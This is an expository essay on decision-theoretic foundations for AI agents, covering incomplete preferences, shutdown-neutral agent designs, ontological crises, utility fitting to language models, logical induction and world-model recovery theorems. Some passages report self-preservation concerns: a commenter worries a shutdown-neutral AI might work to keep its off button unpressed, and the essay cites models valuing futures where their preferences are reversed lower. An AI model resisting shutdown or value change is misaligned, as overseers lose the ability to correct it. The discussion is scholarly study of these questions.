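A commenter answered Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, positive if it would pay to switch and negative if it would demand payment. Suppose also that no series of switches that ends where it began costs the agent money overall. If the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, because otherwise it would lose money over the three switches.

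Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, so it doesn't show that an agent has to maximize expected utility. The commenter had already acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. The two still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had only left an assumption out of an informal summary. The commenter also held that an argument for AI risk has to show why an AI would have goals at all, which coherence arguments cannot do. Bales similarly concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working out what goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than modeling how it makes decisions.

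Hammond's argument, which Thornley's list omits, comes closer to the missing theorem because it derives a complete ranking from behavior in decision trees. But Hammond's consistency premise requires an agent to ignore the options it has passed up, and Thornley's policy depends on those options. So Hammond's argument gives an agent with incomplete preferences a reason to complete them only if the agent accepts that its past doesn't matter to what it should choose now.

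### Choosing with several utility functions

An agent whose preferences have gaps can still use expected utility. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and finds that a convex set of expected-utility functions represents the agent's preferences. The agent prefers one act to another when every function in the set ranks the first act higher. The robot might have one function that favors Ann and another that favors Ben, along with all their mixtures.

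Such an agent can have definite preferences between gambles even when it can't compare their results. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two vans got Ann's parcel and which got Ben's, and someone then put a small bonus in the second van. However the coin landed, the robot can't compare the contents of the two vans, so a principle that considers each result separately permits it to take either. But the second van has the same chances of carrying Ann's parcel or Ben's, plus the bonus. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent in this position must prefer the second van. All the robot's utility functions support this, because they all give that van a higher average.

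*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns Thornley's policy into a general choice rule. Among the plans acceptable at a given point, the agent picks one that was not worse than any of the others at any earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another available one, even under uncertainty. Instead of transitivity, the proof needs only that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

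### Whether the gaps last

An agent with gaps in its preferences may not keep them, even if it can avoid exploitation. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent has a reason to fill the gaps. In their example, two friends share a pizza and accept an exchange only if both prefer the new topping.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
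| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, David and John prefer pepperoni to mushroom and can't compare either with anchovy. Suppose they are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy in exchange, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. One of them vetoes each exchange, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree in advance not to veto either exchange, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

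When the odds are less even, a lottery can still make the deal benefit both of them. If they have anchovy three quarters of the time, David loses by giving up his veto with certainty. If he gives it up with probability 1/3, they have anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom pizzas. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

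Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their friends look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. An agent that compared whole plans from the start would never choose to veto everything, because both utility functions rank another plan higher, so it would get the gain without any agreement. But if the agent can randomize, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of David's and John's utilities, as with the robot's two customers. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

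A commenter on Petersen's essay objected that the rule only makes the agent fill the gaps in its preferences at the first moment instead of later. Thornley wants these gaps in order to design an AI that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. The commenter feared that if such an AI starts by picking a plan in which nobody presses its off button, it would then work to keep the button unpressed. Petersen distinguishes the plans an agent may choose from the one it does choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water still has a gap in its preferences after it starts walking toward the hay. This distinction answers the claim that rationality requires complete preferences, but people affected by the AI will care more about the plan it carries out.

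Learning can also close some gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the robot gives up Ann's job for Ben's, believes the choice is final, and then finds out that it could still switch to a late delivery for Ann. The policy forbids the switch, so the robot behaves as if it preferred Ben's job to the late delivery. But Petersen shows that if an agent can compare options within classes but not across them, its choice will always stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes, however its awareness grows. If it discovers only new ways to reach options it already knew, no gap closes. These results don't cover decision trees with chance events.

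### The case for building AI with gaps

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that a safe AI must be able to handle incomplete preferences. They study an AI assistant that can carry out a new idea, do nothing, or defer to a person who knows her own preferences better than the AI does.

In a simplified case, the robot thinks a new route is equally likely to be 4 better or 6 worse for its owner than the present one. Taking it is worth −1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the owner answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 2 − 5e, which is better than doing nothing if e is below 0.4. But if the robot is certain that the route is 4 better, asking is worth only 4(1 − e) and going ahead is worth 4,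 so it goes ahead without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an AI always defers to a fully rational person, but defers to one who makes mistakes only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and require a choice even when a person can't compare the two. If she then picks at random, she will contradict herself half the time when the same pair comes up again. An AI that assumes her preferences are complete will treat these contradictions as mistakes, which weakens its reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues instead let her accept both options, and fit several utility functions to her choices. In their example, a person has two hidden utility functions, and an option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 on them beats one that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because it is higher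 on both. A third option scores 9.1 and 8.88, which is higher than the first only on the second function, so she accepts both.

This is a good argument for an AI that can represent gaps in a person's preferences, but it doesn't show that the AI needs gaps in its own preferences. For shutdown, the paper drops continuity instead. If obeying an instruction to shut down were worth 100 and each parcel 10, eleven parcels would outweigh the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction priority over any amount of other work. A complete ranking can include this priority.

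### When "delivered" splits in two

Preferences that are coherent today may not determine what the agent should prefer once its model has changed. Suppose the robot has always valued "delivered" at 10 when it crosses the bridge, and then learns to tell intact parcels, worth 12, from damaged ones, worth 2. If 20% of parcels arrive damaged, the old value was correct on average, since 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.

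Now suppose the bridge surface gets worse, so half the parcels that cross it arrive damaged. A delivery by bridge is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. If the bridge has an 80% chance of being open, taking it is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the road, still worth 6, is the better choice. A robot that had never learned the distinction would value the bridge at 8 and keep using it.

The robot's old preferences don't determine the utilities 12 and 2. Utilities of 11 for an intact parcel and 6 for a damaged one also average 10 when 20% of parcels are damaged. With these utilities, a delivery by bridge is worth 8.5 if half the parcels are damaged, so at an 80% chance of "open" the bridge is worth 6.8 and beats the road. Among all pairs of utilities that average 10 at 20% damage, the bridge is better when a damaged parcel is worth more than about 3.3, and the road is better when it is worth less.

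Dietrich's rule that old utilities may change only in their unit and zero point doesn't settle this. Of the robot's three original consequences, only slow delivery and no delivery remain after the split. Changing the unit and zero point can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so the rule requires only that the robot still prefer slow delivery to none. We can keep their values at 6 and 0 for convenience, but the rule doesn't limit the two new utilities.

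The rule has more effect when the agent has more old consequences. Suppose a robot scores consequences by rank, with 1 for no delivery, 2 for a parcel returned to the sender, 3 for a slow delivery and 4 for a fast one. The road leads to a slow delivery. The bridge has a 70% chance of being open and leads to a fast delivery if it is, and to no delivery otherwise. The bridge has an expected score of 3.1 and the road 3, so the robot takes the bridge. It then learns to distinguish two kinds of return, which raises slow delivery to 4 and fast delivery to 5. The bridge now has an expected score of 3.8 and the road 4, so the robot changes its route because of a distinction irrelevant to both routes. Dietrich's rule forbids this, since the score for slow delivery has moved from two thirds to three quarters of the way between the scores for no delivery and fast delivery.

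Dietrich also describes a stricter, "classical" agent, for which the utility of a coarse consequence is always a weighted average of the utilities of its parts. His main axioms allow an agent to value "delivered" at 10 and then value intact parcels at 9 and damaged ones at 1, but a classical agent could not do this. He offers the classical agent as a benchmark and doubts that a real agent could match it, because a real agent would have to weigh possibilities it does not yet conceive of. The weights are fixed, so the coarse value is a good guide only while the damage rate stays the same.

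In 2011 Peter de Blanc called the general problem an "ontological crisis". An agent's utility function may refer to the objects and conditions in its model of the world. If the agent replaces the model, the function may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan until it repairs the function. One approach he considered was to match the conditions in the new model with those in the old one that behave most like them, and carry over the old utilities.

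For the robot, this method would match both intact and damaged parcels with "delivered" and give each a utility of 10. That preserves the old preferences exactly, and the robot keeps using the bridge even though half the parcels break. This is a success if the designer cared only about delivery, but "delivered" may have been a stand-in for what they wanted, and the old utilities don't show which. The problem is worse when nothing matches well. If the robot's new model has shared lockers and customers who move house, it may contain no condition that corresponds to "the parcel is at the customer's address". The designer then has to provide new information about what matters.

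### Fitting utilities to a language model

Among trained systems, researchers have tested the preferences of language models most directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each question, they described two outcomes and told the model to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y.

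They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the experimenters asked only about the most informative ones and checked the fitted utilities on choices they had held back.

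Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so this is strong evidence that these models' preferences are ordered. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the experimenters asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

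These results support transitivity better than completeness. Mazeika and colleagues take decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a question that allows only "A" or "B" gives a model no way to express a gap. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, from July 2026, has the same limitation. Its completeness index measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer, so a model that picked at random between "A" and "B" would get a perfect score. A better test would use Thornley's distinction by finding two outcomes that a model chooses about equally often, improving one slightly, and seeing whether the model now reliably chooses it.

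### Reworded questions and several orderings

Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that scores for a model's cultural values vary greatly with the format and phrasing of the questions, and that reversing the options or negating a statement makes answers less consistent. To address the same worry, *Style over Story* (2025) tests story preferences under five differently worded conditions and shuffles its 200 options on every run.

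Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by translating their questions into other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions and relabeling the options. The utilities fitted to the different versions correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A ranking of hundreds of outcomes can stay much the same while the answers to many close comparisons change, so this result doesn't contradict the critics. Averaging over both orders of the options also hides one kind of instability, because a model that always picks the first option would look indifferent between all outcomes.

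The tests from 2026 are stricter. In the June test by Zhou and Ackerman, the fitted utilities predicted at least 88.9% of the held-back choices for every model in each of four areas. The averages ranged from 92.1% for policies to 98.6% for religions. The models also passed checks for transitivity, but their writing didn't detectably improve when a preferred outcome depended on it.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) tested open-weight models on two factual sets of items, populations and half-lives, and two that call for judgment, jokes and moral dilemmas. The test presented every pair of items in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each of the eight versions repeatedly. Some inconsistency remained after the analysis allowed for wording and order, and several rankings together predicted the answers better than a single ranking.

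A mixture of rankings can produce cycles even if each ranking is transitive. Suppose a model answers by three rankings equally often: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so a money pump that relies on its most common answers would work.

A November test, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), looks for a single ranking of seven moral principles. Models choose which of two violations is worse, for each of the 21 pairs. A ranking passes if the model agrees with it on every pair with at least a set probability, which is one half in the most lenient version. The mixture of three rankings would fail this test. But a model that followed one ranking 60% of the time and its reverse 40% of the time would pass the lenient version, since it would agree with the first ranking 60% of the time on every pair, though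 it would fail if the threshold were 80%.

### Testing an agent that keeps learning

All these tests measure a model at one stage of its training. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for drift within a conversation by asking about seven outcomes at ten points in a long record of software work, and the utilities barely changed. But the record was unrelated to the outcomes and the model's weights stayed fixed, so this shows that preferences can survive irrelevant text but doesn't test whether they survive new learning.

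Another of their experiments shows how easily training can change preferences. They trained a model to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would, and its political preferences shifted, including in scenarios not in the training data. An agent can therefore have coherent preferences before and after an update even if the update changes them. They also found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This shows a preference against such changes, but not that the models' preferences would survive further training.

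For an agent that keeps learning, a tester could save a copy before and after each update and ask both copies the same questions. The comparison needs at least three outcomes that the agent still describes the same way, because with only two, Dietrich's rule checks only their order. The tester should also ask about the parts of any outcome that the agent has learned to divide. If the robot's utility for "delivered" falls from 10 to 7, its values may have changed, or it may only have learned that more parcels break. If it still gives 12 to an intact parcel and 2 to a damaged one, only its beliefs have changed.

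Exploration can confuse the results, because an agent that occasionally acts at random to learn will sometimes reverse its choices for reasons unrelated to its preferences. Qian, Storkey and He (2026) note in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that earlier axioms for rational learners classify such agents as irrational. A tester can avoid these reversals by switching off exploration in the copies.

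Qian and colleagues measure how much value an agent's actions lose compared with the best actions in its deployment environment, which coherence tests do not measure. They prove an upper bound on the difference between this loss and the loss in training. The bound grows with the difference between the two environments, and part of it grows with the square of the number of steps in an episode. A robot that learned its routes when 20% of parcels broke, and now works where half of those on the bridge break, could pass every coherence test. At an 80% chance of "open", it would still take the bridge and lose 0.4 on every trip.

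## Judge agents that cannot do the Bayesian calculation

A robot with coherent preferences and an accurate model still has to work out what the model implies. Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem assume that it has already done so. They require it to know what every act yields in every state, and to have probabilities that respect every logical relation among its beliefs. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, and real agents can't satisfy it. For example, an exact map determines the shortest route through a thousand addresses, but a robot with the map may not have time to find that route.

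### A bet on a distant digit

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that can take either a guaranteed 0.6 or the binary digit of pi at position 10^100, which is 0 or 1. Multiplying the payoffs by ten gives the delivery robot's choice between the road and a bridge that is open only if the digit is 1. Computing the digit is probably infeasible, so the road seems to be the sensible choice, since it is worth 6 and an even chance of 10 is worth only 5.

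But a coherent agent can't give "the digit is 1" a probability of 0.5. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 1, this is a fact of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about another digit. If the digit is 0, the same reasoning gives "the digit is 1" a probability of 0. The only coherent probabilities are therefore 0 and 1, and the robot has no way to find out which is right.

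Dominance is also too strict a standard. The digit has the same value in every possible state. If it is 1, the bridge yields 10 in every state and dominates the road, and if it is 0, the road dominates the bridge. One of the two choices is therefore a mistake by this standard, but the robot can't tell which. Betting arguments have the same fault. Someone who has computed the digit can make a certain profit from a robot that trades tickets on it at 0.5. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this makes the ban on Dutch books implausibly strong, since a bookmaker can exploit an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

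In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that a logical relation should constrain an agent's probabilities only once the agent has proved it, and he weakened the ban on Dutch books to match. The robot may then give the digit a probability of 0.5, but it may also pick 0.9 and take the bridge, because the rules don't determine what it should believe before it has a proof. Savage noticed this gap too, and in a paper of the same year he wanted a theory that would give sensible odds on distant digits of pi and account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

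### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes how an agent's probabilities should change as it thinks for longer. It treats the probability of a sentence on day n as the price of a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. Traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders, using computing time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

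We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the resulting values of its holdings never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible loss would stop growing once the proof appeared, and it would then gain 0.5 every day. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

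Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader can't profit. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, if a sentence states that its own price is below 0.5, and a trader could buy it at every price below 0.5 and sell it at every other price, no price would be stable. But a trader whose orders vary continuously can only go from buying to selling by passing through a price at which it does neither, and that price is stable.

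The theory eventually gives the right odds on digits of pi. Suppose the market prices ever more distant binary digits, and no efficient method predicts them better than chance. If the price of "this digit is 1" kept falling below 0.49, a trader could buy at those times and gain at least 0.01 a share on average, so its total profit would grow without limit. The prices therefore approach 0.5, and at that price the robot takes the road. By a similar argument, if a simple program can list a series of theorems that take a very long time to prove, their prices approach 1 long before the proofs appear. Every price also converges, and the limits form a coherent probability distribution. The agent therefore approaches coherence by thinking, but its prices don't have to be coherent on any particular day.

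Levine suggests using such probabilities when programs can read each other's code. An agent could estimate how likely another program is to cooperate before it has a proof either way.

The guarantees hold only in the long run. If we replaced the first million days' prices with arbitrary ones, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because only unlimited profits count as exploitation. So no single day's belief can violate the criterion. No computable function can bound how long the prices take to settle, since we could use such a bound to decide which sentences are provable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

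Demski's complaint about betting arguments applies here too, since the robot delivers parcels and faces no traders. Garrabrant and colleagues partly answer this complaint. They designed the algorithm to meet only two of the standards that earlier writers had proposed for this kind of reasoning: being computable and being hard to exploit. It turned out to meet ten others as well, including calibration and trust in one's own future beliefs. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about reasoning well, whether or not anyone is trading.

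Logical induction is not a method for making decisions. It doesn't direct the agent's thinking toward the questions that matter for its choice, and using its prices as probabilities to calculate expected utility can fail. Take the operator who closes the bridge if a copy of the robot's program chooses it, and suppose the robot doesn't randomize. If the robot knew it would take the road, it would know the bridge was open and worth 10, so it would take the bridge. If it knew it would take the bridge, it would know the bridge was closed, so it would take the road. No deterministic robot can know everything about its own program and also maximize expected utility here. Oesterheld and colleagues report that an agent using a logical inductor's probabilities has a related problem with what would have happened if it had chosen differently. They don't think rationality should require an agent to randomize,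 although occasional random choices would solve the problem.

### Follow advice that keeps its promises

Their own theory does without probabilities. The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then sees the reward of that option only. It also has a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and predicts a reward for it, called its promise. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements:

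- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It covers every hypothesis on its list. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fell short of the promises must grow without limit.

Suppose the robot bets on a new, more distant digit every day. One hypothesis recommends the road and promises 6. The road always delivers that reward, so the robot can never build up a record against the hypothesis, and its estimate must be at least 6 on all but finitely many days. Since the robot may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 6 on average. The bridge averages 5, so the robot has to take the road on all but a vanishing share of days. If the road were worth only 4, the same argument, applied to a hypothesis that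 recommends the bridge and promises just under 5, would show that the robot has to take the bridge. The robot ends up valuing the bridge at its average reward, without any assumption that it should maximize expected utility. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any option whose average reward is the best prediction the agent can make.

Covering hypotheses also solves some problems that a Bayesian with a full-support prior can't avoid. The robot with the dogmatic prior never tried the bridge, even if it was open every day. Under the new criterion, the robot would have to test a hypothesis that recommended the bridge and promised 9, and it would get 9 when it did. At the worn bridge, the Bayesian robot that believed in a constant rate of opening averaged 5.4. A robot that covers "take the road and expect 6" averages at least 6. Suppose it also covers a hypothesis that recommends the bridge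 if the bridge went unused the day before, promising just under 9, and otherwise recommends the road, promising 6. The robot then has to alternate on almost all days, which earns about 7.5. That hypothesis only has to predict the rewards from following its own recommendations, so it doesn't need a complete model of the bridge.

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among its hypotheses before each decision. A hypothesis can bid no more than the reward it promises and no more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps overpromising becomes poor. On day n, hypothesis number i also receives an allowance, for instance 1/(n × i²). These allowances shrink toward zero but add up to infinity over time, so even a discredited hypothesis gets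 further chances, at longer and longer intervals. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and in general the same amount is not enough.

The theory also applies to agents that face each other. Two identical robots that shared a bridge, and modeled each other as going there at a constant rate, averaged only 3.6. Two agents that meet the new criterion average at least 6 each, because an agent that takes the road expecting 6 always gets it. The theorem also shows that some pairs of these agents, though not necessarily all, come close to sharing the bridge equally, which is worth 8 to each.

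This criterion has serious limits. Like logical induction, it constrains only the long run, so no single choice can violate it. It is also myopic, because it requires the agent to learn which option has the highest reward now, whatever the effect on later decisions. The robot explores because it has to test hypotheses, not because it weighs an immediate loss against later gains. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 10 for charging onto a closed bridge, the robot has to try it. If it then falls into the river, it can still meet the criterion by expecting no reward from then on.

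An older approach judges the agent's whole program rather than each choice. In Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), a program is ideal if it does best among the programs that the agent's hardware can run. Unlike the long-run criteria, this standard applies to finite times. But Oesterheld and colleagues object that the designer, who also has limited computation, then has to find the best program, which is generally hard.

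### What a competent agent's choices reveal

We can also judge a limited agent by its results, without asking how it reasons. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is good enough at goals with several steps, an observer can recover a model of its world from its policy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many conditions, and the agent can always see which one it is in. The probabilities of the next condition depend only on the present condition and action, and they never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any condition to any other.
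- A goal is a series of steps, such as "reach the depot, then cross the bridge", or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest series.
- The agent doesn't randomize. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate.

If p is the true probability that an action leads from one condition to another, the observer's estimate of p is off by at most

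√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.071 if the agent matches the best possible performance, and at most 0.1 if it has a failure rate of 50%. Even at a failure rate of 90%, a depth of 10,001 lowers the bound to 0.022.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the bridge is open when the robot drives up to it. The robot succeeds if it flashes its left light and then finds the bridge open on at most k of 50 visits, or if it flashes its right light and then finds it open on more than k. This goal has a depth of 101, one step for the light and two for each visit. The observer asks which light the robot would flash for each value of k, and doesn't have to watch any of the visits.

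If the bridge is open 70% of the time, an ideal robot flashes right for every k up to 34 and left from 35 on, so the observer estimates the probability as 35/50 = 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 50% may choose the option less likely to succeed, provided that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. So it could switch at any k from 34 to 36, which gives estimates from 0.68 to 0.72.

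Rare events are much harder to recover. If the bridge fails on one crossing in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability of failure. The robot can therefore be very competent overall and still know almost nothing about a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent whose goals must all be met right after its first action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. If all its actions were equally likely to succeed, every choice would be optimal whether that chance was 1% or 99%. The agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to do well.

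Their experiment used a randomly generated world with 20 conditions and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The experimenters then used a simplified version of the method to recover a model from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Depth of goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
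|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked well on average. This is encouraging for using the method on imperfect agents. It is weak evidence about agents in general, because these agents already had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but not that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one. In the first column, where the agents had little training, deeper goals hardly reduce the error, which suggests that the method also recovers the agents' own mistakes.

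### Average performance and hidden conditions

Real agents often randomize, fail completely at some tasks and see only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) extends the result to such agents. The argument starts with a simple bet. Suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.8 and the robot bets on "closed" with probability w. Its chance of winning is 0.8 − 0.6w, which falls short of the best possible chance, 0.8, by a fraction 0.75w. If that fraction is at most 3%, the robot makes the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. A wrong bet lowers the chance of winning by less when the true probability is near 0.5, so good performance is less informative about those cases.

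When the agent can see the present condition, Nayebi bounds the average error of the recovered model using only the agent's average loss over the test goals. One version of the bound is

1.73/√n + 1.5 × average loss,

plus a term of order 1/n, where n is now the number of attempts in each goal. With 1,000 attempts and an average loss of 2%, the two main terms add up to about 0.085. The second term does not shrink as n grows, whereas the bound of Richens and colleagues goes to zero for any failure rate below 100%. An average can hide complete failure at the few goals that would reveal a particular probability.

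When the agent can't see the present condition, the tests have it bet on its future observations, such as whether the barrier will be up if it drives to the bridge. Low average loss then shows that the agent mostly bets on the right side when the probability is not close to one half. But even-odds bets don't reveal the agent's probabilities, since a robot that gives "open" a probability of 0.7 makes the same bet as one that gives it 0.9.

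Nayebi therefore adds bets against lotteries with known chances, which work much like the wheel in Savage's theorem. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 1/(4K²) plus twice the average loss. With ten lotteries and no loss, the typical error is at most 0.05.

These bets make the result about immediate goals less surprising. One-step choices reveal little if the agent only compares its own actions, but they can reveal a probability if it compares an action with a known chance.

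A competent agent must also remember what it has seen about hidden conditions. Suppose the robot sees one of two equally common notices at the depot, and can't see it from the junction where it has to bet on whether the bridge is open. The bridge is open 90% of the time after one notice and 10% after the other. A robot that has forgotten which notice it saw wins half its bets, however it bets, while one that remembers can win 90%. Forgetting therefore loses 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%, of the achievable wins, so a robot that loses less must have kept some record of the notice. The argument applies only to distinctions that the tasks test, so a robot that never has to bet on the bridge can forget the notice without doing worse.

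### A model is not a reason to maximize

These theorems weaken the "as if" objection, at least for beliefs about how the world works. The probabilities that Savage's theorem derives from an agent's preferences need not match anything in the world, and Richens and colleagues note that one might fit a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their method recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent is competent, rather than that its preferences are coherent. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. An observer could then check the model against records of the world for errors. Both versions show that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

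The recovered model also contains less information than a probability distribution over Savage's states. Suppose the bridge is worth 9 when it is open, a ferry is worth 10 when it runs, and each is available on half of all days. The robot takes only one route a day, so its model doesn't show whether both are available on the same days. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to is not, in general, enough to answer such questions. The expected utilities are 4.5 for the bridge and 5 for the ferry either way, but dominance depends on the answer. The ferry dominates the bridge if both are available on the same days, but not if they are available on opposite days.

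The main weakness of these results for a learning agent is their assumptions about the world. Both papers assume a fixed, finite set of conditions with probabilities that never change, so the results don't cover the moment when the robot first meets a sign that bars machines, or first thinks of ice. The recovery theorems for visible conditions also exclude permanent losses such as the fall into the river, because they require that the agent can get from any condition to any other. These theorems describe an agent that is already competent rather than one still becoming so. At the worn bridge, a robot that considered only constant rates would do badly at goals that required it to rest the ramp, so the guarantee would not apply to it. Adapting to a changed world may also require more knowledge. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have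 learned what causes what. An agent that only pursues new goals in the same world need not know this.

These results also don't show that an agent ought to maximize expected utility. They measure competence by the probability of achieving a goal, which is already an expected utility, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. They also leave open how an agent should use its model, even a fully accurate one, when some outcomes are better than others. A robot that knows the bridge is open on exactly 70% of days may take the bridge, because its expected utility is 7 and the road's is 6, or take the road, because the road never yields less than 6.
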